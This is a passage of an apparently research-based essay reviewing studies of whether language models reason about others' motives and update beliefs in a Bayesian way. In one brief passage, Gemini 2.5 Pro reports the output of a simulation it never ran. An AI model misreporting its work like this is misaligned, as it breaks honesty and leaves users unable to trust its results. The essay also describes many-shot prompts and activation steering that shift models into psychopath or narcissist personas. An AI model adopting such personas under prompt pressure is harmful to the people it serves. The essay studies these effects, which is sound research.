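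A language model could match people's accuracy on this game without updating correctly, because many people seem to leave out possible motives. When van Baar's team fitted learning models to the adults' predictions, 87 percent of the adults seemed to consider greed as a possible motive but only 21 percent seemed to consider risk aversion. Among the adolescents, 49 percent considered risk aversion. Leaving a motive out amounts to giving it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise.

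### Play against an adaptive opponent

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, got more encouraging results from the Inspection Game with the roles reversed. The person or model plays the employee for 150 rounds, and the employer is a computer program that adapts to the employee's habits. If the employee always shirks, the program soon inspects nearly every time.

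Sohail and colleagues fitted several models of how a player chooses moves. In the simplest, the player repeats moves that have worked before. A first-order player predicts the employer's next move from how often the employer has inspected. A second-order player also considers how the employer will react to her own moves. The second-order model best fitted the choices of the 67 human participants.

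The researchers ran three of the models twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that asked them to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) had found that asking GPT-4 to predict the other player's move first made it less likely to overlook simple strategies.

| | Ordinary prompt | Asked to predict first | Accuracy of predictions |
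|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | above chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | at chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | below chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – | – |
| People | about 27 | – | – |

*Average payoff per round in the Inspection Game.*

All three models did much better when asked to predict the employer, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. Gemini predicted worse than chance and still earned far more than before. The request probably helped by making the models less predictable, which can raise a player's earnings even if the player understands the opponent no better. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in 1 percent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 5 percent, so a program that tracks habits could easily exploit them. When asked for a prediction, they worked in 40 and 47 percent.

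GPT-5 needed no such prompt. Its payoff did not differ significantly from people's. An account based on second-order reasoning fitted its choices best, but simulations from that account changed moves in 43 percent of rounds, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.

In rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication, GPT-5 beat the human average at every level. It did better as the programs became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. The comparison favored GPT-5 somewhat, because its prompt listed the last ten rounds, whereas people had to remember them and answer within three seconds.

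### Playing well and understanding the opponent

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, measured play and understanding separately. In their version of hide-and-seek, each player chooses one of two places, and the seeker wins if the choices match; otherwise the hider wins. The model's opponents were programs, so the researchers knew the exact probability of each move and, for the more sophisticated programs, the program's prediction of the model's move.

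A player can make good moves while holding inaccurate beliefs. If the hider will go left with probability 0.55, the seeker should go left, and a seeker who thinks the probability is 0.95 will do the same and win just as often. Xie and colleagues saw this when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on good moves. Its play against a sophisticated program improved in both roles. But on a separate set of recorded games, the forecasts of a model trained in this way had more than twice the mean squared error of always answering 50 percent (0.131 against 0.052).

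GPT-5.4 had a similar weakness. When Xie and colleagues showed it recorded games and asked what the opponent expected it to do, its error was again about twice that of a constant 50 percent guess (0.027 versus 0.013). But when they gave it the opponent's true belief, it chose the best available move in 96.3 percent of 54 decisions, up from 66.7 percent when it relied on its own estimate.

GPT-5.4 could also follow an opponent's reasoning almost exactly when the prompt contained the opponent's update rules. In Bayesian terms, GPT-5.4 could update once the rules gave it the likelihoods. But it had trouble working out from the moves alone what kind of reasoner it was facing. The moves contained useful information, since a predictor trained for this task had about a third of GPT-5.4's forecasting error on the same recorded games. However, unlike GPT-5.4, that predictor had been trained on many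 similar opponents.

Trained models have the same difficulty with hidden information. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast move probabilities from prompts that gave the opponent's type and settings. When they removed these details, its error more than quadrupled, from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training with the details missing from half the examples cut the error on prompts without them by about a third, compared with training that always included them. However, forecasts for the simplest of the three opponents got worse.

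These results agree with those of Sohail and colleagues that better play is weak evidence of a better understanding of the opponent. The two sets of results differ on whether asking for a prediction first helps. In live matches of 50 rounds, GPT-5.4 gained 9.0 points as hider when it had to write down the opponent's strategy, its likely next move and the best reply. Its gain as seeker was 1.7 points and statistically uncertain. A similar request lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 27 to 32 points when its opponent followed a simple rule of repeating or switching moves according to the last result. Perhaps the request helps a model that is stuck in a losing habit but disrupts one that is already exploiting a simple pattern. The Qwen comparison is tentative evidence because it used older runs with somewhat different prompts.

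Results for the newest models also appear to conflict, but the two studies asked about different things and measured beliefs differently. Sohail and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 had more accurate beliefs than people about how many steps ahead its opponent thinks. They inferred those beliefs from GPT-5's choices, using a fitted model of how players choose, and good choices don't require accurate probabilities. The hide-and-seek study asked GPT-5.4 to report what move its opponent expects, and its reports were less accurate than a constant answer would have been.

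Neither result contradicts the failure in the Social Prediction Game. In rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, everyone knows the opponent's motive, which is to win. The opponent's method is hidden, but a player can learn much of it from repeated moves in a game that never changes. The observer in the Social Prediction Game faces a new game each round, and the rounds share only the motive she is supposed to find.

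### A rational listener

People's motives are also often fairly clear when they give advice. For example, a friend might recommend a credit card and mention that she gets a bonus if you sign up. You know roughly how much she cares about you and what she stands to gain, and you have to decide whether the card is good.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a rational listener in this position, using a theory that three of them had developed in earlier work on people. The theory starts from a speaker who cares partly about the listener and partly about herself:

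joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The weight λ is the speaker's benevolence. At 1 she cares only about the listener, and at 0 only about herself. She assumes the listener will take her words at face value, and chooses what to say by the noisy-rational rule, with the expected joint reward as her utility. The rational listener instead works backwards from her recommendation to what the card is probably worth, which is a form of inverse planning.

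Suppose a good card is worth 1 to the listener and a bad card −1, the two are equally likely, and the bonus is worth 1 to the speaker. Saying nothing is worth 0 to both the speaker and the listener, and β is 2.

| Speaker | Bonus | Recommends a good card | Recommends a bad card | Card is good, given a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend (λ = 0.8) | no | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Friend (λ = 0.8) | yes | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
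| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | no | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | yes | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

*Probabilities for a rational listener in the credit card example.*

The bonus hardly matters when a friend recommends the card, but it makes the stranger's recommendation nearly worthless. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), recent research suggests that an optimal Bayesian model of this family best describes how people judge advice.

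The listener in the table uses a motive he more or less knows to judge a claim, whereas the colleagues in the rota example know what she did and want to infer her motive. The same equations can handle both problems. If the listener takes the card and it turns out to be bad, the recommendation becomes evidence about λ. With a bonus on offer, the self-interested speaker recommends a bad card 3.3 times as often as the benevolent one, so the odds that the speaker is self-interested rise by that factor. Wu and colleagues did not test this second inference. A model could be good at discounting a salesman's pitch but slow to infer from a supposed friend's behavior that he is self-interested.

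### Three experiments on advice

The simplest test of whether a listener considers motives is to compare how he responds to advice and to something he overhears. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in noisy pictures. The model then saw a number from another player who had had an easier picture. The number was either advice, which might be dishonest, or the player's real answer, which the model had "spied". Both models moved their estimates further toward spied answers than toward advice, as people do. They also moved further when the two players shared rewards than when they competed.

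The models often shifted much more than people did. Human participants moved about a third of the way toward the other player's number, while the models moved more than 60 percent of the way in three of four cases when they reasoned step by step. Wu and colleagues interpret this as too much trust. However, GPT-4o's first guesses were right less than 20 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people, and a player who is usually wrong has good reason to rely on a better-placed one.

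The second experiment varied the speaker and the incentive. A romantic partner, a close friend, a neighbor or a stranger recommended something, such as a credit card, and stood to gain between $0 and $1,000. In separate conversations, the models rated how much each speaker cared about the listener, how attractive each incentive was, and how good the recommended option was. Wu and colleagues put each model's own ratings of care and incentives into the rational theory and compared the result with the model's rating of the option. This is a fairer test than the whistleblower ratings allowed, because it measures whether the model combines its starting beliefs sensibly, whatever those beliefs are.

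| | Correlation with rational listener | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.288 | 0.266 |

*Average correlations in the second experiment. The middle three are reasoning models.*

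The four large models without built-in reasoning did very well. Their judgments were also closer to people's than the rational theory's predictions from those models' own ratings were, which suggests that the models had picked up some human habits of judgment that aren't strictly rational. The prompt stated the incentive, much as the grudge sentence had stated Stephan's motive, which may explain why models that read whistleblowers charitably didn't trust everyone here. Like the correlations for the candy rankings, these correlations don't show whether the models discounted the advice by the right amount.

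The reasoning models' poor results are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.793 when the recommendation was addressed to the model itself but −0.141 when it was helping a user who had received one, so it can evidently do the task in at least one form. Wu and colleagues also capped the reasoning models' output at 750 tokens, which may have cut their reasoning short, and ran them 10 times per condition instead of the usual 40. Results from three early reasoning models under that limit are not enough to conclude that reasoning makes models gullible.

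In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues removed the brand and product names from 300 real sponsorship segments in YouTube videos. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated the channel's trustworthiness, the deal's benefit to the channel and the product's quality. The correlations with the rational listener fell to between −0.01 and 0.19.

Part of this fall probably comes from the material. The made-up speakers ranged from a stranger with $1,000 at stake to a partner with nothing to gain, whereas all of these channels had a sponsor. When motives vary less, they can explain less of the variation in judgments, even for a perfectly vigilant listener. A sponsorship segment also contains real information about the product, and the rational theory leaves that information out.

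But the models also seem to have left some of their information about motives unused. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, the correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and significantly so in eight. With one prompt, GPT-4o's correlation rose from −0.01 to 0.31. With the added sentence, the models generally followed the rational listener more closely on the shortest quarter of the transcripts than on the longest. No human viewers rated the same segments, so it is unclear how much people would have kept the sponsor's motive in mind by the end of a long pitch.

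## In-context learning as Bayesian inference

There is a theoretical reason to expect an ordinary language model to follow Bayes' rule when it weighs a speaker's motives or a traveler's tastes, even though nobody trains it to make such judgments. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from uncertain clues what kind of text it is reading, and no way of doing this predicts better on average than Bayesian inference.

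### Inferring the source of a text

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave this argument its best-known form. Its example is a prompt consisting of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". The last sentence could continue with Curie's occupation, but the first two are evidence that the text lists nationalities, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability.

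In the theory, each training document has a hidden source, which Xie and colleagues call a concept. A concept might be "short biographies", and it determines which words tend to follow which. A model that had learned the training text perfectly would give each continuation the probability

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The last factor is a posterior over concepts. If the concepts are continuous, the sum becomes an integral. The model predicts as if it had calculated this posterior and averaged over it, without necessarily storing the posterior anywhere.

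More examples make it clearer which concept is right, much as watching a colleague over more weekends makes it clearer whether they are selfish. Let r be the average log likelihood ratio per example of a wrong concept to the right one. The odds on the wrong concept are multiplied by exp(n × r) after n examples. If r is negative, this factor shrinks toward zero as n grows, and the right concept dominates the average over concepts.

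Prompts like this differ from the training text. A real biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such improbable jumps can favor a wrong concept by accident. Xie and colleagues proved that if the information each example gives about the concept outweighs the distortion from the jumps, the model's most probable answer still becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit. In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for perfectly trained models under different assumptions about how the examples in a prompt are generated.

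Real training text is too messy to test this on, so Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. The networks became more accurate as the prompts included more examples and as the examples got longer. They learned nothing from examples when all the training text came from a single concept, or when a prompt used a concept that was missing from the training text.

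### Why the theorem doesn't cover stories about people

The proof assumes that the language model fits its training distribution exactly and that each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a word at each step. The right concept must be among those in the training text and must not rule out anything in the prompt. The examples must be independent of one another, and the marks that separate them must not point strongly to a wrong concept.

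A story about a colleague breaks most of these conditions. Its sentences depend on one another, and its author chose which weekends to mention. The colleague's real motive may be a mixture that few writers have described. Post-training also moves most models away from the distribution of ordinary text.

Even where the theorem applies, it only covers the top answer after unlimited evidence. An observer who gave every example half its proper weight would multiply the odds on a wrong concept by exp(n × r/2), which also shrinks to zero as n grows. She would satisfy the theorem, but after five weekends she would still have updated far too little.

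The theory also has a problem that better mathematics wouldn't fix, because it describes a posterior over kinds of text rather than over people's motives. Suppose a prompt says that a colleague took the easy shift two weekends running. For the observer who started at 9 to 1 in favor of "generous", the probability that the colleague is selfish is 0.44. But people who write such things down are usually complaining. If 80 percent of texts that begin this way go on to call the colleague selfish, a perfect predictor of text should give that continuation a probability of 0.8. Both numbers follow from Bayes' rule, but the second is the probability that the text will call the colleague selfish, not that she is.

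Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general point that a language model can put most of its probability on one next word while much remains uncertain about the underlying question, or spread it over many words when the answer is clear but can be worded in many ways. They conclude that designers of AI systems should track beliefs in a separate Bayesian program and treat the language model as one of its sources.

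### The order of the evidence

If a set of observations is exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally probable, a Bayesian observer must reach the same conclusion whatever order they arrive in. Conversely, by a theorem of de Finetti, any predictor that treats observations as exchangeable behaves, under mild conditions, like a Bayesian observer with some prior. Checking whether a model's conclusions change when the observations are reordered is therefore a good test of whether it updates as a Bayesian would, because the test doesn't require knowing the model's prior.

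The networks that Xie and colleagues trained already failed it. With four examples in the prompt, rearranging the same four changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this kind of failure into a formal objection. They tested the martingale property, which every Bayesian observer of exchangeable data must have:

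probability of an outcome next time = average probability of it later, after imagining what happens in between

The rota example shows why. An observer at 9 to 1 in favor of "generous" expects an easy shift next weekend with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.35. If she imagines an easy shift that weekend, which she does 35 percent of the time, her probability of an easy shift the weekend after rises to 0.41. Otherwise it falls to 0.32. The average is still 0.35, as it should be, since she has learned nothing by imagining. If a model's average changes when it generates its own data, it is treating that data as new evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

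The motivating case is a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company might ask a language model to fill in the other 50 results and use the completed table to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model violates the martingale property, the decision can depend on the order in which it fills in the missing results.

Falck and colleagues had six models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, continue lists of random outcomes. With 50 yes-or-no outcomes in the prompt and 25 more to generate, most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference model, though GPT-4 often didn't. Departures from that range became more common when the models generated 100 outcomes. When the outcomes came from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. Both models they tested on verbal descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses also deviated.

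Falck and colleagues also measured how fast a model's uncertainty shrinks as it sees more data. In Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, uncertainty shrank more slowly than a Bayesian observer's would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. The researchers regard the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian as falsified.

This seems right as a claim about exact Bayesian inference, but long continuations are a harsh test. Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of error at each step adds up. At 1 percent per step, a model has a 63 percent chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. A model that reads about five weekends and answers one question doesn't generate a long continuation. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) adds that a drifting belief is hard to distinguish from random variation in sampling when researchers see only the sampled outcomes, so it uses the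 model's probabilities instead.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the violations and ask how much they cost. They split a model's average error, measured as the extra bits it needs to encode what happens next, into two parts:

average error of one ordering = error of the prediction averaged over orderings + cost of using a single ordering

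Suppose the right probability is 0.7, and a model answers 0.5 for one order of the evidence and 0.9 for the other. The average of the two answers is exactly right, but a user who sends the evidence once gets only one of them. The user's expected log loss is then, on average, 0.17 bits higher than it would be with an answer of 0.7.

With 256 yes-or-no outcomes in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B was only 0.020 bits worse than the Bayesian reference, and the 14B version 0.011 bits worse. Predicting 58 percent heads for a fair coin gives an error of about 0.02 bits. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the frequencies seen so far. This difference was largest after few examples, when a frequency count gives probability zero to any outcome that hasn't happened yet.

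That is a good defense of the models as predictors, but a weaker defense of their judgment of a person from a few acts. Few stories contain 256 choices, and for short prompts Chlon and colleagues report that the order-averaged prediction stayed within 0.2 bits of the Bayesian one. A gap of that size would still allow a prediction of almost 75 percent for the fair coin. Someone who asks a model about a coworker once also gets the answer for a single ordering of the evidence rather than the average over orderings.

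Sensitivity to order can also be correct when the evidence is about people. If the colleague shared the bad shifts in spring and took the easy ones in autumn, she may have changed, and the reverse order would suggest something different about her now. Chlon and colleagues likewise average only over orderings that leave the meaning of the task unchanged. An experimenter using order to test motive attribution would have to say in the prompt that the person's character stayed the same, or that the weekends appear in random order.

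### The number of contrary examples a strong prior needs

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise account of how a model abandons a strong prior. It treats examples in the prompt as evidence and steering, which directly changes a model's activations, as a shift in the prior.

The prompts ask the model whether it would say a given statement, such as one about doing whatever it takes to get what it wants. Up to 128 similar exchanges precede the question, and in them the assistant answers as a psychopath, a narcissist, or someone who believes life has no meaning would. The model's prior probability of giving such answers is very low. The answer that fits the persona is "no" for half of the statements, so a habit of saying "yes" can't explain a shift toward the persona's answers.

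The predicted belief in the persona is

log posterior odds = log prior odds + γ × N^(1−α) + s × m

N is the number of examples, γ is the weight of the first one, and α sets how quickly later examples lose weight. Steering with strength m adds s × m regardless of the number of examples. At α = 0, the equation is Bayes' rule with equally informative examples. Bigelow and colleagues allow α to be greater than 0 because earlier work found that models gain less and less from each additional example.

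When its output is converted back into probabilities, the equation gives an S-shaped curve. The answers barely change at first, then switch over a fairly short stretch and level off. Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation at steering strengths they had left out when fitting it. For Llama 3.1 8B, its predictions correlated with the model's behavior at 0.98 on average across the five personas. The correlation was 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B, and 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B, though the 70B model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

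Setting the log-odds to zero gives the point at which the model switches. Without steering, it is

N = (−log prior odds ÷ γ)^(1 ÷ (1−α))

For Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted switching points correlated with the real ones at 0.97. We can apply the formula to the rota by giving the first easy shift a weight of 0.98, the natural logarithm of 2.67.

| Prior odds on "generous" | α = 0 (Bayes' rule) | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
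|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 99 to 1 | 5 | 10 | 22 |
| 999 to 1 | 8 | 17 | 50 |

*Easy shifts needed before "selfish" becomes the more probable motive. The values of α are illustrations, not measurements.*

With no discount, raising the odds from 99:1 to 999:1 adds three weekends. With α at 0.5, it adds 28. A model that discounts later examples can therefore seem to revise weak assumptions readily but barely change strong ones. The conservative observer gives every choice half weight, whereas this model's average weight per choice keeps falling. At α = 0.5, it is a quarter after 16 choices. The beliefs that Sobotka and colleagues decoded from Llama showed a similar decline.

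Discounting is an error only if the choices are independent, unlike those of the colleague with a sick parent.

The close fit is also weaker evidence that the model follows Bayes' rule than it looks. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the prior, the weight of the evidence and the discount from the same behavior they wanted to explain, and they fitted their curve to averages over 100 random prompts. The correlations confirm the shape of the curve, but they don't show that each example moved the model by the amount Bayes' rule requires. Every example in the persona prompts also pointed the same way, whereas a real colleague's behavior can be mixed, with some generous acts and some selfish ones.

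The persona questions are also about the model's own answers. A model that starts to answer like a narcissist has picked up a role, and it might do that faster or more slowly than it would conclude that someone else is a narcissist. I expect the S-shape to carry over to judgments of other people, since any observer who adds up log-odds produces one, but not the number of examples.

The account of steering may explain why Gemma's duty rating for the whistleblower hardly moved at first and then fell steeply. When a belief starts out close to certain, equal decreases in its log-odds barely lower its probability at first, then lower it much faster.

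### Coins and buttons

Random devices make cleaner tests than personas because the experimenter knows the likelihoods. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models often started with poor priors about how the coin would land. After they saw flips, their predictions broadly followed the Bayesian posterior, and Gupta and colleagues attributed most of the remaining error to the priors rather than the updating.

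The flips also influenced the models more than the prompt's statement of the coin's bias. Someone who fully trusted that statement would ignore the flips, so the models either treated it as unreliable or gave it too little weight. In the whistleblower stories, by contrast, Gemma followed the stated grudge more closely than the employee's actions. Perhaps a sentence about a grudge has more influence because statements about characters in stories are usually true, while a model can easily continue a run of coin flips without any hypothesis about the coin.

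*BayesBench* (2026) gives a less flattering picture of coin flipping. Its models saw 100 flips, one per turn, and predicted the next one after each. A Bayesian observer who starts with no idea of the bias should give heads the probability

(1 + number of heads) ÷ (2 + number of flips)

which is 0.745 after 75 heads in 100 flips. The models usually moved in the right direction. Smaller ones often stayed too close to the middle, and larger ones often went too far, toward 0 or 1.

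Part of that overconfidence may come from asking the models to predict a flip. The best guess for a coin that lands heads three times in four is always "heads", so a model trained to give the best answer will put nearly all its probability on "heads", however strong a bias it has inferred. The flight models that imitated the Bayesian Assistant were too decisive in the same way. The larger models might have looked much better if they had been asked how often the coin lands heads.

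In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, people played a similar game in which they pressed four buttons to find the biased one. That button showed red 90 percent of the time, and the others 50 percent. Each red light multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one, rather than any particular other button, by 1.8. Each green light divides those odds by 5, so one green outweighs two reds. The 46 people who finished all their games found the right button about 61 percent of the time, and the best possible player would find it 67.8 percent of the time.

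The experimenters measured losses from pressing uninformative buttons separately from losses from drawing the wrong conclusion. People lost 1.5 points through poor pressing and 5.8 through poor inference. Models with extended reasoning lost 5.1 points through poor pressing and 2.9 through poor inference. The reasoning models were thus better than people, on average, at inference, which is the part that matters for reading somebody else's story. Turning on extended reasoning cut a model's inference loss by 10.9 points.

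The fitted behavior also distinguishes "stubborn" players, who give early evidence too much weight, from "forgetful" ones, who favor the latest. Reasoning moved models toward weighting all rounds equally. In one game, the evidence favored button C for about ten rounds and then switched to A. With high reasoning effort, the activations of gpt-oss-20b moved from the pattern for C to the pattern for A within a few rounds, but with low effort they stayed near C to the end. This is a single game, but it resembles the case of the colleague who turns out not to be generous, except that the mistaken belief came from earlier rounds of the game rather than from years' worth of text about what people are like.

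### The size of updates in larger models

In all these tests the experimenter fixed the likelihoods. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, let the models supply their own. In one of their ten categories, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers" and then names a favorite author. The experimenters measured how probable the model found Jane Austen and William Shakespeare before the remark and after it. They also measured how probable it found the remark coming from an admirer of each. Bayes' rule then says how far the model should have moved:

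change in log-odds between the authors = log likelihood ratio of the remark

All the quantities come from the model, so wrong estimates about Austen's readers don't invalidate the test. Imran and colleagues compared the two sides of the equation in 6,460 cases per model.

| | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
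| Pythia | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 64% |
| Pythia | 12 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Falcon 3 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

*Observed updates compared with those required by each model's own likelihoods. A Bayesian observer would have a correlation and a slope of 1.*

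Larger models did better, and the correlations in the table themselves correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The slope corresponds to the weight on evidence in the weighted form of Bayes' rule, and it was well below 1 for every model. Qwen's slope of 0.48 is almost exactly that of the half-weight observer of the rota.

This is the most direct evidence that models update less than their own probabilities imply they should, and it concerns a person's tastes, if not their motives. But I think the slopes may exaggerate the shortfall. The likelihood is the model's probability for one exact phrase, and an admirer of Austen could express the same taste in many other ways. This adds random error to the expected update, which flattens the slope even if the model updates perfectly. Imran and colleagues found the lowest slope where the wording was most improbable, which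 fits this explanation, though they leave the cause open. They tested only models without post-training, none larger than 15 billion parameters, and none that reasoned before answering.

### Exact posteriors with reasoning

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested newer models with and without reasoning. They first checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95 percent with critics than at least 90 percent, and someone who bets as if it could will lose money whatever happens. When the questions came in separate conversations, most models broke such rules in more than half of 30 scenarios. When the questions came in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10 percent of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one scenario.

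An experimenter who asks a model for a prior in one conversation and a posterior in another may mistake ordinary inconsistency for a failure to update. Asking for both in the same conversation avoids this, but then the model can see its earlier answer and may stick to it.

To test the updating itself, Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six experiments that help tell them apart. The names are made up, so a model can't recall anything about them. The prompt gives the prior, how the proteins' properties vary, how each experiment responds to those properties, and the results so far. The model has to return a probability for each protein.

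Without reasoning, all five models did this badly. The modern ones often picked the most likely protein but gave it a probability that was much too high or too low. When they also chose which experiment to run next, they ended up giving the true protein a probability at least 30 points lower than a Bayesian program did.

Reasoning changed the result almost completely. In the simpler worlds, the reasoning models' probabilities were nearly identical to the exact posterior after any number of experiments up to six. The models set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were arithmetic slips. They also tended to recheck correct answers for thousands of tokens.

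In harder worlds the likelihood has no exact formula, so an observer has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation without a hint, but it had no way to run one, so it either approximated too crudely or reported the output of a simulation it had not run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a proper simulation and came close to the right posterior.

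The other task was Twenty Questions about animals, where the model itself judged how well each animal fitted each answer. Reasoning again helped a lot. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own judgments for up to ten questions.

These results supersede much of the earlier evidence from small models. Given the prior and the likelihoods, a current reasoning model can work out the posterior, and one that can run code can do so even when the mathematics is intractable. If such a model still calls the colleague generous after five easy shifts, difficulty with Bayes' rule is probably not the reason.

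### Supplying the likelihoods

The protein prompts included all the information needed for the calculation, leaving only the arithmetic. A prompt about the rota describes only what the colleague did, so the reader has to decide which motives are possible, how common each is, and how often a person with each motive would take the easy shift.

The last of these can matter more than any error in the calculation. The observer who thought generous people take the easy shift 49 percent of the time applied Bayes' rule perfectly but updated only half as fast as one who put the figure at 30 percent. More reasoning about Bayes' rule will not remove this difference, because it comes from their estimates.

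Some evidence suggests that models can supply likelihoods. GPT-4o gave good ones for the man walking past three restaurants once Gelpí and colleagues asked for them one at a time. In Twenty Questions, the models produced their own likelihoods, but these concerned facts on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether a penguin swims. The game also tests only whether a model is consistent with its own judgments, so a model that was consistently wrong would pass. It is much harder to estimate how often a decent physician reports a colleague's fraud, and the answer probably differs between hospitals.

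Another difficulty is that an observer may never consider the true explanation for a colleague's choices, such as a medical appointment every Saturday. Even perfect updating will then move her steadily toward the best of the explanations she did consider, all of which are wrong. This problem did not arise with the protein prompts, which named all eight candidates.

We could test whether a reasoning model updates correctly by its own standards by asking for its list of motives, its prior and its likelihoods before showing it the evidence from the weekends. To check whether those standards are accurate, somebody would have to record how often people known to be generous take the easy shift.

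## Anchoring and confidence in model judgments

When someone asks a model for its opinion of a colleague and then shows it more evidence, the first answer stays in the conversation, and the model reads it again before giving its next opinion. If that opinion has hardly changed, there are three possible causes.

The model may give too much weight to a prior it learned in training and too little to everything in the prompt. It may instead be anchored, giving too much weight to one part of the prompt, so that an earlier value pulls its estimate even if that value is irrelevant. Or it may favor an answer it has already given, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. This can only happen if the earlier answer is visible to the model, so an experimenter can test for the bias by hiding that answer.

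### Hiding a model's first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how Gemma 3 12B revises its answers after advice from another model. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2026; the figures here come from the 2025 preprint.) They asked 2,000 questions with two possible answers, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. A second prompt repeated the question and reported another language model's answer and its stated accuracy, from 50 to 100 percent. The experimenters invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. The second prompt also showed Gemma's own first answer in half the conditions and "xx" in its place in the rest.

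Kumaran and colleagues didn't ask Gemma how sure it was. They took the scores that the network gave to "a" and "b" just before it answered and turned them into probabilities:

confidence in a = exp(score of a ÷ 3.3) ÷ [exp(score of a ÷ 3.3) + exp(score of b ÷ 3.3)]

The experimenters chose the divisor, 3.3, to bring Gemma's confidence as close as possible to how often it was right. Without the divisor, Gemma's confidence looks far too high. With it, a raw probability of 0.99 becomes 0.80. Because this measurement doesn't appear in the conversation, the experimenters knew Gemma's initial confidence even when its initial answer was hidden from it. They couldn't have done this with people, who remember what they said.

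| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

*Gemma's average confidence in its first answer, minus the confidence of a Bayesian observer with the same prior and advice.*

When Gemma received no advice and couldn't see its first answer, it was almost exactly as confident as it should have been. Seeing that answer raised its confidence by 0.21, although the answer contained no new information, and Gemma then kept its answer every time. When an adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 85 percent of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39 percent if it was visible.

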